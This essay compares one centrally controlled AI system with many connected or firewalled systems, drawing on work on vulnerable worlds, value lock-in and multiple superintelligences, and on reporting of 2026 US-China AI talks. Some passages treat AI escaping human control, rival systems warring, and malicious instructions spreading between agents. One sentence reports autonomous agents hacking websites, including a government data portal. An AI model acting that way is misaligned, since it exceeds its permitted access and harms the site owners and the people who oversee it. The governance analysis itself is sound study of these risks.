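Rivals who accept a few common rules out of fear still have to decide what sort of world those rules should protect. That world could have one centrally controlled AI system, many systems that people can use across borders, or many systems behind firewalls. "One system" means a singleton that keeps its supremacy with the help of AI, whether people or the AI itself is in charge. People can sensibly work for an unlikely outcome or resist a likely one, so the likelihood of a single winner doesn't determine which arrangement would be better.

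Much of the disagreement comes from people fearing different things. Those who worry most about a terrorist making a plague with a downloaded model want an authority that can stop him wherever he lives, while those who worry most about tyranny don't want any authority to have that reach.

### What a single controller could prevent

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or only moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Hanson's reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes one of Bostrom's examples, in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can make a nuclear bomb. No government could confiscate all the world's glass. If one person in a million wanted to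 use such a bomb, a city of ten million would have ten such people.

Luckily, real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology we will no longer have this kind of luck, and that civilisation will then almost certainly face devastation unless it has closed two gaps in its governance. The first is that governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things. The second is that the world can't reliably make states cooperate when each has a vital interest in defecting, as in an AI race where every developer would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. A singleton could close both gaps, because it could police everyone and would have no rival to race against.

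Having more operators can raise the risk of catastrophe. If, hypothetically, fifty independent operators each had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting someone cause a catastrophe with their AI, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. With a single, equally careful operator, it would be 1 per cent.

Bostrom says all this counts in favour of more surveillance and policing, though other reasons may outweigh it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and defences may improve along with weapons. The calculation also assumes that the single operator would be as careful as each of the fifty, although it would have no competitors to expose its lapses.

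### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A controller strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could probably also prevent its own removal. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), argue that advanced AI could keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed statement of values without any change.
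2. AI systems that can do whatever people do could run an institution that pursues those values, and could check its decisions against the stored original.
3. If the institution has no rivals, hardly anything could remove it from outside, and it could prepare for most natural disasters.

The second step requires AI that keeps the goals its developers give it, which no developer can yet guarantee. A way to guarantee it would also make lock-in easier.

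*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this could work politically. Rulers depend on large numbers of people whose loyalty may waver. In November 1989, for example, an East German border officer opened his gate to the crowd without orders. Leaders with AI soldiers and officials could manage with far fewer human supporters, and could count on the AIs permanently. The constitution of a global government could last an extremely long time for the same reason, and because no other state would compete with it.

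A regime with a constant chance *h* of falling in any year has an even chance of surviving for about 0.69/*h* years. That is about 69 years if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and about 6,900 years if loyal AI reduced it to 0.01 per cent.

A world government founded in 1800 with these tools would probably have protected slavery, since slave-owners would have helped to write its constitution. People founding one now could be just as wrong about something, and they can't tell what it is.

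Defenders of a singleton can reply that its founders could leave the large questions about humanity's future open. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to reflect on what future it wants. A singleton could keep the peace in the meantime under a constitution that later generations could amend. But the founders would have to make amendment hard enough that the people in office can't remove the limits on their own power, which would also make the founders' own mistakes hard to correct. The plan also relies on rulers eventually giving up power even though no rival could force them to.

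Technical failure is easier to guard against than abuse of power. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while computers without its software kept working. A singleton could get the same protection by running several different AI systems, but this would not protect people from a ruler who abused all of them.

### What many connected systems offer

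In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for different "experiments of living" because people are fallible about what makes a good life and learn partly by seeing how other people's choices turn out. If one country's AI tutors encouraged children to argue and another's drilled them in the classics, parents everywhere could compare the results after ten years. With a single tutor for the whole world, they would have nothing to compare. Mill's argument also favours connected systems over walled ones, since people learn little from the experiments if they can't see the results or copy what works.

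Joel Leibo and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They doubt that reasonable people would eventually agree on values, and would rather design AI around the ways communities live with disagreement. Laukkonen and colleagues, who draw on that work, add that alignment always starts from some culture's point of view, so many people will find any single set of values unhelpful or even harmful.

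Several systems can also check one another. A bank could ask one company's AI to look for sabotage in code that another company's AI wrote. If two AI systems too powerful for people to defeat came into conflict, people might still decide the outcome by choosing which one to help. These checks are much weaker if the systems share blind spots, as separately built models often do.

Self-determination is another reason for having several systems. It holds even if one system would govern better, because a people that chooses its own AI badly has still made the choice itself. The two main human rights treaties of 1966 both begin with the right of all peoples to determine their own political status. In practice, however, a government usually chooses the AI, and it may not have consulted its people.

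History seems to support the pluralists, because some of the last century's worst disasters, such as Stalin's terror and Mao's famine, happened under rulers whom nobody could check. The argument that AI could escape human control used to rest mostly on thought experiments, but there is now some evidence for it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions OpenAI's admission that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Variety is also not always reassuring, since few people would feel safer if every country had its own nuclear weapons.

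### Would five systems be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligent systems would probably be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, but if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be. Those may be enough to protect humanity, and even if they aren't, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

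They call this judgement tentative. Even if many of the systems were aligned, a long war between them could kill human bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, humanity might be safer gambling on one system.

The comparison also depends on how many of the systems have to be aligned. Take five, each with a 0.6 probability of being aligned, independently of the others. The probability that at least *k* of them are aligned is

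Σ C(5, *j*) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4⁵⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to 5,

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* systems out of five.

With five AI systems, aligning one is enough if it can protect everybody from the other four. Aligning three is enough if a majority can decide what happens. All five have to be aligned if any one of them could cause a catastrophe that the others couldn't stop, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

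Failures may also have common causes, such as a flawed training method that every developer uses. A simple way to include this is to assume that all five systems turn out the same way with probability *c* and are otherwise independent. The chance of a safe outcome is then *c* × 0.6 plus (1 − *c*) times the figure for independent systems, and *c* is also the correlation between any two systems.

| Correlation *c* | One is enough | Three have to be aligned | All five have to be aligned |
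|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Correlation moves every figure towards 0.6, the chance that a single system is aligned. This removes most of the benefit of having five systems if one aligned system is enough, but it helps if all five must be aligned. The 0.4 row roughly matches the correlation researchers found between the forecasting errors of different model families. Nobody has measured the correlation for alignment, which could be much higher or lower.

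Suppose each AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the figure Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use, and that the systems are independent. The chance that at least one of five is aligned is then 41 per cent, but the chance that at least three are is only 0.9 per cent. A single system would therefore be much safer than five that decide by majority vote. Requiring a majority helps only if each system is more likely than not to be aligned. Their thought experiment therefore supports having several systems only if a minority of aligned ones can protect humanity.

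The risk of war reduces the advantage further. If a world of several systems has a probability *w* of ruinous war, the five independent systems beat the single one only if 0.99 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.6, which means *w* must be below 39 per cent. If three of the five have to be aligned, *w* must be below 12 per cent.

### Competition and fragile values

Even without a war, competition between the systems could gradually erode what people care about. Suppose two groups of equal wealth have AI systems that invest on their behalf. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on things that bring no return, such as festivals and care for the dying, so it grows by 9 per cent. After about 250 years, the second group has a tenth of the first group's wealth. If AI sped up growth so that full reinvestment doubled a group's wealth every year,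 the gap would become that large in about 45 years. Groups that kept their festivals would have less and less influence, even though nobody had decided to give festivals up.

But the group that keeps its festivals is still getting richer, so it loses its way of life only if wealthier groups can buy or take what it needs. Secure borders and property, or a common tax on the most aggressive investors, would protect it. These protections require some cooperation between the systems, though much less than a world government would.

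A deeper doubt is whether several AIs would be any better than one if human values are fragile, as Yudkowsky claims. He argues that an enormously powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of those values might create a world with almost nothing in it that people care about. Several such AIs might divide the world and each remake its own part, or they might agree on a joint plan. A woman who cares above all about deciding for herself how to live would be no freer under five blocs that each enforce a different orthodoxy than under one, and a joint plan could ignore her as completely as a single ruler would.

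Having more systems raises the chance that one of them shares her values, but if small differences matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks, that chance may remain low. A better reply is that AI systems built on human cultures would differ far less from one another than from an AI with an alien goal. Nearly all would value health, friendship and children. If the woman can move, the blocs may also compete for people like her, but this requires open borders, which the firewalled arrangement may not have.

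### What firewalls protect, and whom

A firewall can protect a weaker society from a foreign government that gets its way just by threatening to withdraw its AI. It also protects against gentler pressure, since children who ask a foreign system about everything may grow up with the assumptions built into it. And it gives a small society time to build its own AI.

Walls between AI systems also contain failures. Suppose five systems each have a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious failure, such as a malicious instruction that spreads from one AI agent to the next. If every failure spreads to all five, the chance of a worldwide failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent a year. If the walls are perfect and failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about three in a billion. The true benefit would be much smaller, because some failures would get through the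 walls and others would have common causes. Walls can also slow down repairs, because engineers who find a flaw in one bloc may be unable or unwilling to warn the others. And separating the software won't stop the spread of a disease that someone designed with AI.

A firewall does the most harm to people who disagree with the government behind it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a worsening institution, leaving and complaining. Consulting a foreign AI is an easy way of leaving, and a firewall removes it. If the approved system also does not help with petitions, complaining becomes harder too. Emigrating is expensive, and people are less likely to consider it if the only AI they can consult describes life abroad as their government would like, which weakens the defense that people behind a firewall remain free to emigrate.

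A firewalled society also loses the comparisons with other countries that helped abolition and votes for women spread. A firewalled world might therefore have several smaller lock-ins instead of one large one. That is still better than a single worldwide mistake, since one bloc's errors would not bind the others, but it would do little to help the people living under those errors.

Firewalled AI ecosystems also make rivals more suspicious. A government that can't see what another bloc is training has reason to assume the worst and speed up its own work. The United States and the Soviet Union eased a similar fear by using satellites to count each other's missiles. Satellites can also spot large data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

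Many of these harms come from applying a firewall to everybody. A state could keep foreign AI out of its ministries and power stations while leaving citizens free to use it at home. It would still get most of a full firewall's protection against threats from abroad, and dissenters would keep their access to other views. A government that also blocks its citizens from using foreign AI is probably doing so more to protect itself than to protect them.

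### A shared minimum with local variety

A mixed arrangement would require every AI system to follow a short list of shared standards and leave the rest to local choice. Political philosophers discussed this kind of arrangement long before AI, and they disagree about what would keep it stable.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a framework in which people can found any community, including strict religious or communist ones, provided nobody has to join or stay. A common authority stops communities from attacking one another and protects the right to leave. Chandran Kukathas wants communities to share even less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Outsiders may not reform a community, however illiberal, as long as its members are free to leave. Critics reply that this freedom means little to a girl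 whose community has given her no money and hardly any schooling.

The same criticism applies to AI. Someone who has used one assistant since childhood can't easily leave it if it holds all her records and she has never heard of another. For her right to leave to be effective, she would have to be able to move her data, use a different system and find out that other systems exist. Kukathas would probably think that guaranteeing all this interferes too much with the islands.

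In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that a society with many religions and philosophies can hold together if its members support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He calls this an overlapping consensus and contrasts it with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. Iason Gabriel applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers need to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different beliefs, rather than the one true morality, and he suggests human rights as a possible basis for a worldwide overlapping consensus. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights suggests that countries can agree on the wording of such principles, but its record on enforcement is discouraging.

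Laukkonen and colleagues list values that recur in many cultures, including physical and psychological safety, relationships, and the ability to make choices and find meaning in life. They acknowledge that agreement on these is incomplete, and that some political traditions put collective stability or institutional authority first. Longer lists are also harder to agree on. If five powers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting any given standard, all five will accept a single standard 77 per cent of the time, but a full set of ten only 8 per cent of the time.

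States can most easily agree on standards that protect them from one another. No government wants foreign AI systems to attack its power grid or help terrorists make a plague. Nozick and Kukathas both rely on the right to leave, but that right protects people from their own rulers, so the governments whose citizens need it most have the least reason to accept it. Minimum standards negotiated by rival states are therefore likely to improve safety more than freedom.

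### Who enforces the minimum?

If nobody enforces the minimum, it restrains only those who would have kept to it anyway. But an enforcer able to stop even the strongest state from breaking it would be close to a singleton. Its mandate might exclude taxes and religion, but that limit would hold only if something could keep the enforcer within it, and by assumption no state would be strong enough.

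One way around the problem is to separate inspection from force. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check nuclear material in most countries, but has no army. It can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. This keeps the agency from ruling anyone, but also lets a determined state defy it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. AI inspectors would have a harder job in one respect, because a stolen model fits on a portable drive, but they could visit the large data centres that developers need to train models.

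Great powers can also enforce a rule on each other by threatening to retaliate. If breaking the rule would gain a state 10 units of advantage and retaliation would take away 40, the state should keep the rule as long as it expects the others to detect a breach more than 25 per cent of the time. This arrangement isn't a singleton, because no single body stands above the rest, but it is a modus vivendi and would fail if one side gained a decisive strategic advantage. It is also less equal than it looks, because if two powers agree on a rule and impose it on everyone else, the other countries are in much the same position as they would be under a singleton.

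Each state could police its own citizens and companies, leaving a common body to deal only with relations between states. That body would then have far less power over individuals than one might expect from Bostrom's argument. But a single careless or corrupt state could shelter the group that everyone else is trying to stop, so the common body would still need to inspect how well each state enforces the rules.

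### What the United States and China have agreed

Any serious minimum needs the consent of the United States and China. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports.

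The channel could be useful even between governments that share no values. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and specifies who would answer at each end. Handling a stolen model would require very different officials from handling a market crash.

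The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and that it rules out autonomy for "major military actions". Only the first description would clearly cover a drone's choice of target.

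VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account says the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it does not mention limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the new understanding covers more, but that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

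People can also be involved in a decision but have little control over it, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make.

The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a practical step towards a shared minimum, because governments that use similar tests can more easily agree on what counts as dangerous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

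The two powers also disagree about who should write common rules. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel. Favouring the United Nations carries little risk for China, because its veto in the Security Council protects it from the council's strongest measures.

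Britain wants to give other countries a part in writing the rules for AI. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to get the members to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises an article in Politico, reports that few people know what form the agreement would take and that it needs American and Chinese approval. One person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. British officials are likely to start with private talks and leave any substantial announcement for later.
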